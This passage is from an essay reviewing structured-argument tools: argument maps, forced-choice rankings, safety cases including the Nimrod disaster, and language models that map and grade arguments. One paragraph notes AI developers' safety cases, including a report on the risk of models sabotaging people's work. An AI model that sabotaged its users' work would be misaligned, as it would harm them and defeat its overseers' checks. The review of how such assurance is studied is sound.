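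The number of comparisons is another difficulty, since 1,000 arguments form 499,500 pairs. Marcoci and colleagues show that a sorting method could rank them with about 30,000 judgments, even with three raters for each comparison. If raters prefer X to Y and Y to Z, the method skips the comparison of X and Z, on the assumption that they would prefer X. That assumption held for 90 per cent of the experts' sets of three arguments but only 74 per cent of the novices'. With three novices per comparison, the sorting method gave nearly the same ranking as comparing every pair, with a correlation of 0.91. With one novice, the correlation fell to 0.58.

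### Predicting accuracy from the wording

Marcoci and colleagues also tested whether software could predict from an argument's language alone whether its answer was accurate. They took the 148 arguments about the nine problems that both groups had judged and measured 121 features of each, such as its length and how often it used negative words. One measure, taken from research on successful forecasters, counts words that refer to past cases or make comparisons, such as "last", "average" and "than".

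The share of comparisons an argument won among the experts had a correlation of 0.41 with the accuracy of its answer. The correlation was 0.34 for the novices' choices, 0.35 for the number of people in the team that wrote the argument, and 0.27 for the argument's word count. The novices had read both the problem and the arguments, but their choices predicted accuracy only slightly better than word count did.

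The researchers then trained a statistical model on all the features. It predicted accuracy better than word count did when it was trained on other arguments about the same problems, but it struggled to match word count on new problems. It had evidently learned much more about what right answers to particular problems looked like than about good reasoning in general. The version that worked best on new problems was trained on the novices' choices and used only two features: phrases that add supporting detail, such as "moreover", and comparison words.

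A model like this doesn't evaluate the argument itself. In the bridge dispute, it would give a report almost the same score whether the second gauge was said to agree or disagree with the first. The model can still predict accuracy to some extent because careful people are more likely both to get the right answer and to write a fuller explanation. That could make it useful for sorting reports by people who are trying to be right. But an advocate who knew which features the model scored could raise the score of a false argument by adding comparisons and a few uses of "moreover".

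The same problem could affect human raters. Novices who compared an argument from the largest teams with one from the smallest chose the larger team's about 82 per cent of the time, and experts did so about 85 per cent of the time. Larger teams were more often right, but they also wrote more. The researchers doubt that length explains the preference, because team size was only weakly related to how often raters chose an argument on the nine shared problems. Still, none of the teams was trying to mislead the raters, so the study can't show how well people would resist an argument written to look good.

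### Better reports and truer answers

The SWARM and TRACE studies measured the quality of people's reasoning, and both found that the team's own platform improved it. The ACH experiment measured whether people chose the right answer and found almost no improvement. BARD's markers gave points for both correct answers and good explanations, so its results combine the two. SWARM may also have made answers more accurate, because a group that catches its members' mistakes should be right more often, but the published effect of 1.37 doesn't measure how much more often.

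The forced-choice study allows a rough estimate of the gain in accuracy. If SWARM's scores correlated with accuracy as strongly as the experts' choices did (0.41), a report that scored 1.37 standard deviations higher for reasoning would be, on average, about 0.56 standard deviations more accurate (1.37 × 0.41). That would still be a valuable gain, but less than half the published one. It could be smaller if the platform mainly helped analysts explain conclusions they would have reached anyway, or larger if group discussion corrected errors that raters tend to miss. To measure it, researchers would need to give analysts questions whose answers will become known and count how often the analysts using each method answer correctly.

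## Why most tools stalled and where structured argument lasted

The independent test of IARPA's four reasoning platforms ended early because the volunteers left, and most tools for structured argument have had similar trouble keeping users. In *Arbital postmortem*, Alexei Andreev recalls that he looked for similar projects before agreeing to build Arbital and found "a huge graveyard" of them. Joyce, who runs the Society Library, has counted about 168 attempts to fix debate and accepts that most deserved Scott Alexander's scorn. Researchers have also studied the failures, for example in *Understanding Failures and Potentials of Argumentation Tools for Public Deliberation* (De Liddo and Strube, 2021).

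People who have built or rejected these tools offer four explanations: structuring an argument takes too much work, too few people want to argue carefully, a map takes away a persuader's control over emphasis and credit, and nothing depends on the result. These explanations lead to different predictions about which tools should have survived.

### The work of structuring an argument

In the late 1980s the American computer scientist Jeff Conklin and colleagues built gIBIS, a program that drew Kunz and Rittel's issue-based maps so that software designers could record the reasons for their decisions. Conklin and others who had worked on such programs reviewed the results in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005). Reports of "cognitive overhead" appeared almost as soon as people used the software.

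A study of beginners found that they had to separate ideas that a speaker had run together, decide what type each one was, give it a short label and link it to the rest, all at the same time. Suppose a councillor says, "We can't close the bridge during the harvest, so why not lower the weight limit?" While the meeting continues, the mapper has to split this into an objection to closing the bridge and a new answer to the main question, word them both and attach them in different places.

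Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall described the same resistance in several kinds of software in their 1999 article "Formality Considered Harmful". They thought extra work was only part of the problem. People often can't say what type an idea is until they have finished thinking about it, much of what they know is hard to put into words, and a structure that suits one task may not suit the next. The councillor may stop typing if forced to choose between "answer" and "objection" too early.

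The effort is a bigger obstacle because it mostly benefits other people. Buckingham Shum and colleagues cite Jonathan Grudin, who studied software for groups, as arguing that such systems can't have one set of people do the work while another benefits. A designer who records a decision mostly helps a stranger who may have to change the program years later. Similarly, the hours spent building a debate map mainly save time for its readers.

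If this explains the stall, tools should have lasted where the benefit was immediate, and some evidence suggests they did. In the early 1990s Conklin and colleagues launched QuestMap, a commercial successor to gIBIS. It eventually disappeared from the market, but a few organisations used it heavily for a long time. Conklin later described one, an environmental group at the utility Southern California Edison, that used it for about ten years. The next program, Compendium, was designed for a trained facilitator who draws the map during a meeting. Participants can see immediately whether the facilitator has understood them, and they leave with a shared record. In one industrial field trial, a team skipped the graphics and recorded more than 2,300 requirements and design decisions as indented text.

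However, making the work easier has not been enough alone to attract or keep users. *Socratrees*, a debate website that avoided complicated types of claim and link, invited the public to try it for six weeks. *Socratrees* (2018) reports that 18 people posted 128 statements, with the researchers supplying replies. The study was only exploratory, but it offers little evidence of public demand for a simpler tool. Volunteers in the IARPA test also left SWARM and TRACE, even though both needed almost no training.

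The best evidence that structure needn't put people off comes from BCause, a discussion site built at the Open University in Britain. *New Technologies for Public Deliberation* (De Liddo, 2022), a talk about the site, concludes from experiments that arranging posts as positions with arguments for and against them did not reduce engagement, and that users needed no training. *BCause* (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2023) describes an experiment with 216 people from Mechanical Turk, in 12 groups of 18. Three groups used a plain chat page, and the other nine each used one of three versions with pros and cons. Discussions in the structured versions were more cohesive and less polarised.

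That result is encouraging about usability, but it can't show whether people would take part on their own. Participants earned $10 an hour, had to contribute at least twice to complete the task, and joined discussions the researchers had started. BCause also requires much less of its users than a full argument map, since they don't have to supply unstated premises or group co-premises. When Anastasiou, De Moor and colleagues took the site to two real communities, they met new hurdles, and they treat the step from a tool individuals can use to one a community finds useful as a separate problem.

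### Whether anyone wants to argue carefully

Alexander thinks the hardest problem is attracting users. He compares an argument site to a dating app, which is useless until it has enough members for anyone to find a suitable partner quickly. Dating apps often fail to attract that many people, and he expects the promise of logical accuracy to attract fewer than the promise of sex. He also doubts that people like arguing online. He thinks they like taking shots at opponents, which sometimes leads to an argument. He enjoys publishing his own opinions but finds defending them frustrating, so he doesn't want to do it in a more finicky format. The closest thing to a success he can name is r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds, using ordinary comments.

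Joyce agrees that people fighting on social media won't use maps, but says maps were always meant for people outside the argument, such as a council member who has to vote tomorrow and hasn't read the research. Many of these people never need to see the boxes and lines, because the Society Library can turn the map into a briefing, a report or a model for comparing options. The map lets someone check where the briefing came from.

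This is a good answer to the dating-app comparison, since a council member doesn't need an opponent to be online. But instead of attracting a crowd, someone has to pay staff, and work on the Diablo Canyon map stopped when the money ran out. It's also unclear how many readers ever check a briefing against the map. Joyce would like schools and governments to adopt this kind of inquiry as standard, but concedes that "people will only do it when forced".

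A tool can draw on an existing audience to attract users for a while. According to *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022), Debategraph attracted far more people than most such tools, partly because the CNN programme *Amanpour* used it in several episodes. The organisers of the Deliberatorium's Italian trial recruited supporters of one party, and nearly a third of those who enrolled posted something. Both cases suggest that people will join a mapped debate if someone they already follow invites them, but the invitation doesn't give them a reason to come back for the next one.

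Arbital seems to support both the labour explanation and Alexander's. Andreev took a month away from the project in early 2017 and returned convinced that almost everyone wanted better online discussions but almost nobody would do any work for them. He had already found that very few people wanted to write the site's mathematical explanations, though many wanted to read them. He admits that he saw the same trait in himself.

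But the project had so many other problems that it is weak evidence about argument tools in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky's description of the design ran to 55 pages, and for a long time Yudkowsky was the software's only serious user. The programmers built features, including a question-and-answer system, before they had users. They disagreed about how soon to look for users, and Andreev burned out twice. The team added voting on claims only after the original plan had failed, and split up within months. A commenter on *Arbital postmortem* pointed out that before writing any code, the team could have tested its main assumption, that people would write for free, by asking people to write.

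### Emphasis and credit

An advocate might reasonably prefer an essay to a shared map, because an essay's writer decides the order of the points and how much space each objection gets. On a shared map, each claim gets a box of the same size, and other people may reword it, move it or attach an objection directly beneath it. Alexander says he would put up with a fussier format if it convinced people more efficiently, but he thinks formal argument maps are an inefficient way to convince anyone.

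The most detailed account of this comes from another commenter on *Arbital postmortem*, a mathematician whom the team invited to write in 2016 but who made only a few small edits. The commenter found it easy, even addictive, to answer questions on Math.StackExchange, where a particular person asks for help and then thanks the answerer in public, but Arbital offered no such reward. Writing one part of a sequence also meant fitting into other people's framing and relying on explanations the commenter hadn't checked. Andreev similarly observed that people are especially unwilling to do the extra work if their name isn't on it.

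This is one person's recollection, and it concerns explanations of mathematics, where nobody was trying to win. Wikipedia is also hard to explain under the theory. Joyce cites it as proof that volunteers will structure and source contested claims on a large scale, yet its editors get very little credit and can't protect their wording. One reply under the Arbital post suggests that Wikipedia depends on a fairly small number of people with unusual motives, and that it probably grew out of an existing community of wiki users. That may well be true, but a debate site that found a few such people could then also manage without credit.

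Joyce's older examples fit the theory better. They include Plato's dialogues and Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, which states objections to each thesis and then answers them. These works have much of the structure of an argument map, but each had a single author, who chose and worded the objections and had the last word. Advocates may be more willing to use structured argument when they can draw the whole structure themselves.

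### Verdicts and decisions

Most maps leave the reader to decide whether an objection succeeds, so a busy person may feel no better off than after reading an article. But this doesn't explain the stall, because tools that calculate a verdict have done no better. According to *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond*, tools that both display and process arguments are technically very accomplished but have stayed in the research laboratory.

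A verdict helps only if somebody will act on it. Mathematicians act on a passing check in Lean though no law requires it, but a councillor who dislikes a computed verdict on the bridge can reject the attacks and base scores that produced it.

Most debate maps also were not tied to a decision. The Italian discussion, for example, ended with a non-binding vote. *BCause* (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2025), a later paper on the same site, lists the gap between public deliberation and policy among the main problems to solve. By contrast, the designers who used QuestMap had to choose a design anyway, and they used the map to help choose it. This suggests that having a decision to make matters more than having a verdict. A large body of structured argument outside the debate sites could be used to test this idea.

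### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators be required to produce safety cases. British regulations have required them for offshore installations since the early 1990s, and British nuclear operators must produce them too. Some customers also require them, such as Britain's defence ministry when it buys aircraft. The car industry's international standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, requires one as well.

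Many safety cases are mostly prose, but engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. It breaks a claim about safety, called a goal, into smaller goals until each one is small enough to support directly with evidence. A safety case for keeping the bridge open might have three levels, the overall claim, two narrower claims and the evidence for them:

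- **Goal 1:** The bridge is acceptably safe for lorries of up to 44 tonnes.
  - *Context:* "Acceptably safe" means a chance of collapse below 1 in 100,000 a year.
  - *Strategy:* Show that each identified cause of collapse is under control.
    - **Goal 2:** No crack will reach a dangerous size before the next inspection.
      - *Evidence:* Readings from two gauges, calibrated separately.
      - *Evidence:* An analysis of how fast cracks grow in this steel.
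    - **Goal 3:** No lorry heavier than 44 tonnes crosses the bridge.
      - *Evidence:* A year of records from an automatic weighing station.

On the diagram, goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and items of evidence, which GSN calls solutions, are circles. A small diamond under a goal means that nobody has supported it yet. The context box defines "safe" before anyone argues about it, a step that debate maps often neglect. The strategy box explains how the smaller goals together support the larger one, much as Toulmin's warrant connects a datum to a claim.

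The word "identified" in the strategy is the weak point. If nobody thought of a flood washing away the riverbed under the piers, all three goals could have excellent evidence and the bridge could still fall down. No diamond would mark the gap, because the diagram would have no goal to put it under. Even a careful reviewer who checked every box could approve the diagram.

The firm that wants approval usually writes or pays for the whole safety case, so it keeps the control over emphasis that it would lose on a debate site. The original Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) also had no symbol for an opponent's objection. In 2021, the community that maintains the GSN standard added a way to show challenges. Safety cases can take a huge amount of work, but companies have written them for decades because they can't open the plant or sell the aircraft without one.

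### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the defence ministry had prepared its safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the preparation of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

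The probable cause was escaped fuel reaching a very hot air duct. The safety case covered fuel and hot ducts in that part of the aircraft, but rated the chance of a fuel leak as "improbable", a term reserved for something that might happen to one aircraft in the life of the whole fleet. The fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year. This danger was already in the document, unlike the flood in the bridge example, and anyone who compared the rating with the maintenance records could have found the mistake.

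Haddon-Cave concluded that nobody with the job of checking had looked hard enough. BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not tell the ministry how many there were when they met and it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports. A general belief that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for more than 30 years underlay these failures. The requirement for a safety case gave all three organisations a reason to finish the document, but none seems to have had an equally strong reason to find fault with it.

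He recommended shorter documents that the people who fly and maintain the aircraft can understand, and wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that the title didn't assume the conclusion. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a related criticism in 2011. She argued that people who set out to prove a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is, so she would rather have engineers look for ways it is unsafe. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses rests on the same idea.

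The Nimrod disaster shows that a company can meet a requirement for a structured argument with one that contains an error this large. A single disaster can't show that safety cases do no good, though. Nobody knows how many accidents they have prevented, because regulators introduced them alongside inspections, new equipment and other rules, and there is hardly any controlled evidence.

### Putting a number on confidence

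If reviewers can't be relied on to read a safety case closely, calculating how much confidence it deserves may not solve the problem. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence, some using Bayesian networks and others using different ways of combining uncertain evidence. The inventors had usually supported their method with a single example in which the answer looked sensible. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that all 12 methods could give implausible results.

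For example, suppose a simplified safety case covers ten hazards. An engineer is 95 per cent confident that nine of them are under control but has no evidence about the tenth, which could destroy the aircraft. Averaging the ten figures, with the tenth counted as zero, gives 85.5 per cent. That sounds fairly reassuring, although no sensible reviewer would approve the aircraft. Multiplying the figures gives zero, which is a better answer here. But a case with 100 hazards, each 95 per cent certain to be under control, would then score about 0.6 per cent, so a more thorough list of hazards could make a system look hopeless.

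Graydon and Holloway recommend that nobody rely on any such method to approve a critical system until someone has tested it properly, for example by checking whether its scores would have picked out past failures. Even a well-tested method would have started from the rating "improbable" if applied to the Nimrod's safety case.

### AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI systems have begun to write arguments of this kind. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. In October 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the conclusion but not with all the reasoning. Anthropic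 published further reports on this risk in 2026.

Most of these documents are prose rather than GSN diagrams, and they exist mainly because of the companies' own policies. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI go further. They promise to give the regulator a written justification for accepting a model's risks and to state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions could be useful to a reviewer because they are specific enough to check later.

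### Which explanations survive

The clearest difference between the tools that lasted and those that stalled is what the people doing the work got in return.

| Tool or document | Who structured the argument | What they got for it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims on Arbital | Volunteer bloggers | Little credit and few readers | Too few joined |
| Deliberatorium trial | Party volunteers, with moderators | A non-binding vote | Active for the trial, with little adoption since |
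| QuestMap | Teams and facilitators at work | A shared record of their own decisions | A few long-term users, but the product ended |
| Mapping courses | Students | Marks and feedback | Still taught |
| Society Library maps | Staff | Wages | Still working in 2026, when grants allow |
| Safety cases | Manufacturers and operators | Permission to sell or operate | Routine for decades |

The amount of work can't alone decide whether a tool lasts, since a safety case takes far more work than a post on Arbital. Work stops people when somebody else gets the benefit, as Grudin argued. The shortage of users looks more like a result of this than a separate cause, because students and manufacturers use these tools when a teacher or regulator requires it. Alexander is therefore probably right about sites that rely on volunteers, and Joyce is right that other users exist, though most of them need an employer,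 a deadline or a rule to make them take part.

The explanation about emphasis and credit is plausible but has the least evidence behind it. Safety cases fit it, since the author controls the whole argument, but Wikipedia counts against it. A computed verdict doesn't seem necessary, because regulators have accepted safety cases for decades without one. Having a decision that depends on the argument matters much more, and nothing else on the list better separates the cases where structured argument lasted from those where it stalled. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because it rests on a handful of cases that differ in many ways.

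The arrangement that keeps people writing structured arguments also gives them a strong interest in the conclusion. A regulator can easily tell when a safety case is missing, but rejecting a bad one takes someone with the time and knowledge to compare its claims with the maintenance records, and the authority to say no. The independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case hadn't read the reports. By contrast, a sceptic could rerun the check on the Riemann proof without trusting the people who wrote it.

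## Language models as map-makers and reviewers

Much of the work that put people off argument tools was clerical: splitting a speech into claims, wording them and linking them. A language model can do all of this, so nobody has to be given credit or wages for it. It can also draft objections, so users don't have to wait for an opponent to join a website. But somebody still has to judge the premises and objections, and a model's map may contain mistakes that a careful person wouldn't have made.

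### From text to map

Programs that map arguments usually work in three steps. They mark the passages that belong to an argument, label each one as a claim or a premise, and decide for each pair whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. Given the minutes of the bridge meeting, a program should pick out the engineer's gauge reading and the haulage firm's remark about calibration, skip an announcement about parking, and record that the remark attacks the argument based on the reading. If the program misses the remark in the first step, the later steps can't add it.

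For the first step, Cakar and Kristensson trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a standard collection of student essays (*The Argument is the Explanation*, 2026). It scored 94.44 on macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each category), beating the best comparable earlier result by 5.7 points.

That is a very good score on a narrow task. The model had to decide whether each word began, continued or ended an argumentative passage, or lay outside one, so it got most of the credit for a passage even if it marked the start a few words late. When Cakar and Kristensson counted only passages with exactly the right boundaries, it scored 86.97. They also merged claims and premises into one category, which skips the second step, and tested the third step on different texts.

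For that step they used about 290 short texts in which people had already marked the passages. GPT-4.1 scored 81 at deciding whether one passage supported another, attacked it or did neither. The finished system uses a much smaller and cheaper model, which scored 79 but missed 30 per cent of the attacks. A missed attack can change which arguments are accepted, because under Dung's rules one unanswered attack is enough to reject an argument.

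Cakar and Kristensson give no score for the whole process, but a rough estimate is possible. GPT-4.1 found the exact boundaries of 86 per cent of the passages. If it also got 80 per cent of the links right, about 59 per cent of the real links would have both ends and the relation correct (0.86 × 0.86 × 0.8). This estimate is probably too low, since a boundary that is wrong by one word seldom matters.

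False links may be a bigger problem. Suppose a document has 20 claims, and each one except the conclusion supports or attacks one other. The program checks every pair in both directions, so it considers 380 possible links, of which only 19 are real. In the test, the small model wrongly linked 19 per cent of the unrelated pairs. If it performed as it did in the test, it would find about 15 of the real links and add nearly 70 false ones. The test didn't reveal this problem because at most about half of its pairs were unrelated.

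Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation on a large map, since the 5,862 items on the Diablo Canyon map would form about 34 million pairs. Limiting comparisons to claims in nearby sections reduces the work, but the system may then miss an objection that comes 50 pages after the claim it attacks.

Student essays are also easier to map than most arguments. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 46 tasks involving arguments. One task was to find the exact boundaries of argumentative passages in text from the web. The best model trained for the task scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-4.1 scored 21 without training for it. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 86.97 for essays, because the models and training differed, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about using the essay score to predict results on other kinds of text.

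Cakar and Kristensson also tried their system on longer documents. It found one attack for every 12 supporting links in a risk assessment written by a team of AI agents, and one for every four in the first Obama–McCain debate of 2008. One would expect proportionally more attacks in a debate. The researchers then planted facts that contradicted statements they had picked from the risk assessment, and the system flagged the contradictions. This is a useful demonstration, but it doesn't show how many contradictions the system would miss in a document that nobody had prepared.

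The Society Library has built the largest maps, using AI. Joyce puts them at ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon map. At the manual rate, a full-time researcher would have needed about 40 years to build a map that large. Joyce gives no figures for how accurate the AI-built maps are.

### When the model writes both sides

Language models can also write the arguments themselves. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a model to judge whether a claim is true in three steps:

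1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it then writes an argument for and against each of those.
2. In a separate prompt, the model rates how compelling each argument is, from 0 to 100 per cent. These ratings become the base scores.
3. DF-QuAD, the formula applied earlier to the bridge dispute, computes the claim's final strength. The program answers "true" if this is above 0.5.

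The claim also needs a base score, which can be a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate of whether the claim is true. The choice makes a big difference to accuracy. Freedman and colleagues tested 500 claims of each kind, half of them true. These are the percentages that two of OpenAI's models judged correctly, using one argument on each side:

| Claims about | Model | Direct answer | With arguments, starting from the model's estimate | With arguments, starting from 0.5 |
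|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | GPT-4o mini | 78 | 81 | 74 |
| Questions needing several steps | GPT-4o mini | 77 | 74 | 66 |
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4o mini | 74 | 71 | 62 |
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4o | 85 | 83 | 74 |

The method does about as well as asking the model directly when it starts from the model's own estimate, and with 500 claims a difference of two or three points could be chance. It does clearly worse when it starts from 0.5, so that only the arguments count. The models' direct answers evidently drew on information that was missing from the arguments they wrote and the scores they gave those arguments. Adding more arguments helped only a little. With a starting value of 0.5, it raised GPT-4o's result on the medical claims from 74 to 76.

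The user gains a way to correct the answer. In one example, the model wrongly judged a claim false because it gave a fallacious opposing argument a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to true. If, for instance, the supporting argument had scored 0.6 and the claim had started at 0.5, the change would have raised the claim's strength from 0.35 to 0.55.

Freedman and colleagues prove that such corrections never push the verdict the wrong way. For example, raising the score of an argument against a claim can't make the claim stronger. A user who argues with a chatbot doesn't have this guarantee. But the proof doesn't depend on the user being right, so someone who wants a false verdict can get one just as reliably.

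They call the map a faithful explanation because the verdict follows from it by a known formula, but this is true only of the last step. The user can see that an argument scored 0.9, but not why the model gave it 0.9 rather than 0.5, and that score may have decided the verdict.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public tool that lets anyone try the method. Users can change the scores with sliders, add arguments and upload documents for the model to draw on. The tool stops at two layers of arguments to avoid overloading people, but two layers with four supporters and four attackers each already make 73 boxes. Nobody has yet reported whether ordinary users find the model's mistakes or mostly adjust the sliders until they get the answer they expected.

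### Later versions

In the original method, a correction affects only one claim. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) had a model read four clinical guidelines on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and build a general map of arguments for and against each of nine treatments. For each patient, their program, ArgEval, removes the arguments that don't apply and scores every treatment. A correction to the general map therefore carries over to later patients.

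The researchers tested this on 360 invented patients, using rules checked by an oncologist to decide which treatments were right. At first, 80.1 per cent of the recommendations from one version of ArgEval matched the rules. The researchers then looked at its mistakes on a single elderly patient, adjusted the scores for one form of radiotherapy and clarified two descriptions about surgery. The match rate across all the patients rose to 87.8 per cent, a gain of about 250 correct recommendations out of 3,240.

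The corrections improved ArgEval a lot for very little work, but they only brought it level with the same language model asked directly, which had matched the rules in 87.75 per cent of cases. The people making the corrections also knew the right answers, and the patients differed in just five respects, so one mistake was likely to recur many times. Errors in a shared map also spread as widely as corrections do. Before any corrections, ArgEval's match rate ranged from 44 to 88 per cent depending on its settings, and Dejl and colleagues think it varied this much because any flaw in the general map affects every later case.

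The original method did less well in a test with newer models. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, used it to predict outcomes, such as which side won, from transcripts of debates, court cases and online discussions. It predicted about 65 per cent of 2,186 outcomes correctly. The model it used, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, got 74.4 per cent right when asked directly.

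The paper's own method, Qnt-Arg, did better. It writes arguments from the viewpoint of each person in the transcript, scores separately how good each argument is and how relevant it is to its target, and takes its starting estimate from another model built to give probabilities. Qnt-Arg was right in 78.4 per cent of cases, compared with 77.0 per cent for the other model alone, a gain of about 31 correct predictions out of 2,186. The arguments helped most when the starting estimate was close to 50 per cent. When that estimate had a confidence of at least 80 per cent, they corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33.

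The formula seems to have helped. When Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the same map and scores but had it pick the winner without the formula, it was right in only 75.1 per cent of cases. But a program could do well on these transcripts by recognising what persuades audiences, without judging which side deserved to win.

Qlt-Arg, a method for checking facts, uses attacks differently. In one example, the question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A headline said it had, but the article beneath it explained that vomiting had caused a tear. Given only the retrieved text, DeepSeek answered "yes". Qlt-Arg rated the article as more credible than the headline, so the article attacked and defeated the headline, and DeepSeek then answered "no". Conflicts like this were fairly rare. In 73 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, the attack graph eliminated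 no evidence.

### How well models grade arguments

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) points out that the strength formulas don't set the base scores. So when a language model supplies those scores, the verdict can be no better than the model's grading.

Grading was the weakest of the skills Ajjour and colleagues tested. The nine grading tasks included choosing the better of two arguments, rating an argument low, medium or high, and deciding whether a claim needs revision. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average score of 0.477 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five tasks have two possible answers, three tasks have three, and one has six, so random guessing would score about 0.41 if every answer were equally common. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family, and Mistral-22b tended to choose the favourable answer.

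All eleven models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 may grade much better. The human labels are also imperfect, and a model that judged correctly would lose points wherever the labels were wrong.

Comparing arguments in pairs gives somewhat better results. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge 13,952 pairs on three questions: which argument was more logical, which was more persuasive, and which did more to help resolve the disagreement. They turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ and assumes that

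P(argument i beats argument j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four.

The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, agreed with the human choices at a kappa of 0.493. In the earlier forced-choice study, agreement was about 0.41 between two novices and about 0.62 between two experts. The tasks differed, but this suggests the model was about as good a judge as an ordinary person. The rankings matched the human ones less well, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.48. Only one crowdworker had judged each pair, so some of the disagreement may come from crowdworkers' errors. All 12 models were open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generation, which was already old when the study appeared in May 2026.

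*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments for and against a policy that earlier research had already rated as strong or weak. On one of the two topics, drilling, two of the models showed some of the expected preference for strong arguments over weak ones. On the other, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did. A model that can't reliably tell these arguments apart would probably do worse when an advocate has tried to hide an argument's weaknesses.

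### A grammar checker for reasoning

The US intelligence services have planned a more modest use of AI, in which software comments on a person's draft but the reader still judges it. IARPA, which had funded the CREATE platforms, announced the REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) in January 2023. The programme's manager, Steven Rieber, had spent years training analysts in structured techniques and noticed that they were too busy to use them. With REASON, an analyst would press a button and get comments on a draft's evidence and logic, much as a grammar checker comments on its prose.

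In DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, Rieber described how the software might find a report that the analyst had overlooked and that contradicts the draft, which would make the analyst less confident in the conclusion. He also explained that checking reasoning is harder than checking grammar because real-life reasoning about complex issues has no formal rules like those for grammar and spelling.

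The programme's launch statement, IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), gives the example of "Curveball", a source who made up nearly everything American intelligence had on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. REASON would suit this case only in part, because software can find contrary evidence that an analyst has missed, but here people discounted or ignored such evidence, and the warnings about Curveball never reached policymakers.

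An analyst can ignore a bad comment on a draft, which gives commenting a clear advantage over computing a verdict. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, but it is more dangerous for the software to find nothing wrong with a bad report, because the analyst may then assume the reasoning is sound.

IARPA planned two phases, of 24 and 18 months, with an independent team to test the software. Proposals were due in May 2023, so even with an immediate start the work would have lasted until about November 2026. The programme's page, IARPA's *REASON*, still lists only the aims and the closed call for proposals, with no test results or indication of whether the work has finished. There don't seem to be any published results elsewhere. The idea remains attractive because it requires so little work from the analyst, but there is no public evidence yet that it improves reports.

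### Who checks the map

People who drew maps by hand had at least read what they were mapping. A map ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon one would have nearly 60,000 items. Spending one minute on each would take almost 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work. If only 1 per cent of the items were wrong, the map would have nearly 600 mistakes.

Checking a sample takes much less work than checking the whole map. If a reviewer picks 300 items at random and finds no mistakes, the error rate across the map is probably below 1 per cent. That is still weak evidence for any particular conclusion, because one wrong link can reverse it. The reviewer also has to go back to the sources to find what the model left out.

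Freedman and colleagues suggest measuring which arguments affected the verdict most, so that people can check those first. In the bridge dispute, that would lead a councillor to the reply about the second gauge, but not to an objection that the model didn't generate.

Using a language model to review an argument map can save labour, but a model reviewing its own map may repeat its mistakes. Suppose a model overlooks a serious flaw in 10 per cent of the arguments it maps, and a reviewer also overlooks 10 per cent of such flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a flaw in 1 per cent of the arguments. If the reviewer is the same model and misses 60 per cent of the flaws it missed the first time, the figure is 6 per cent. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposal for recording AI reasoning that is unrelated to the Syracuse platform, similarly argues that when a model evaluates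 its own answer, it may agree because its training made the answer familiar rather than because the facts support it.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer removes random slips, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. In the pairwise study, the models changed their answer in fewer than 8 per cent of cases over three runs, yet even the best model agreed only moderately with people.

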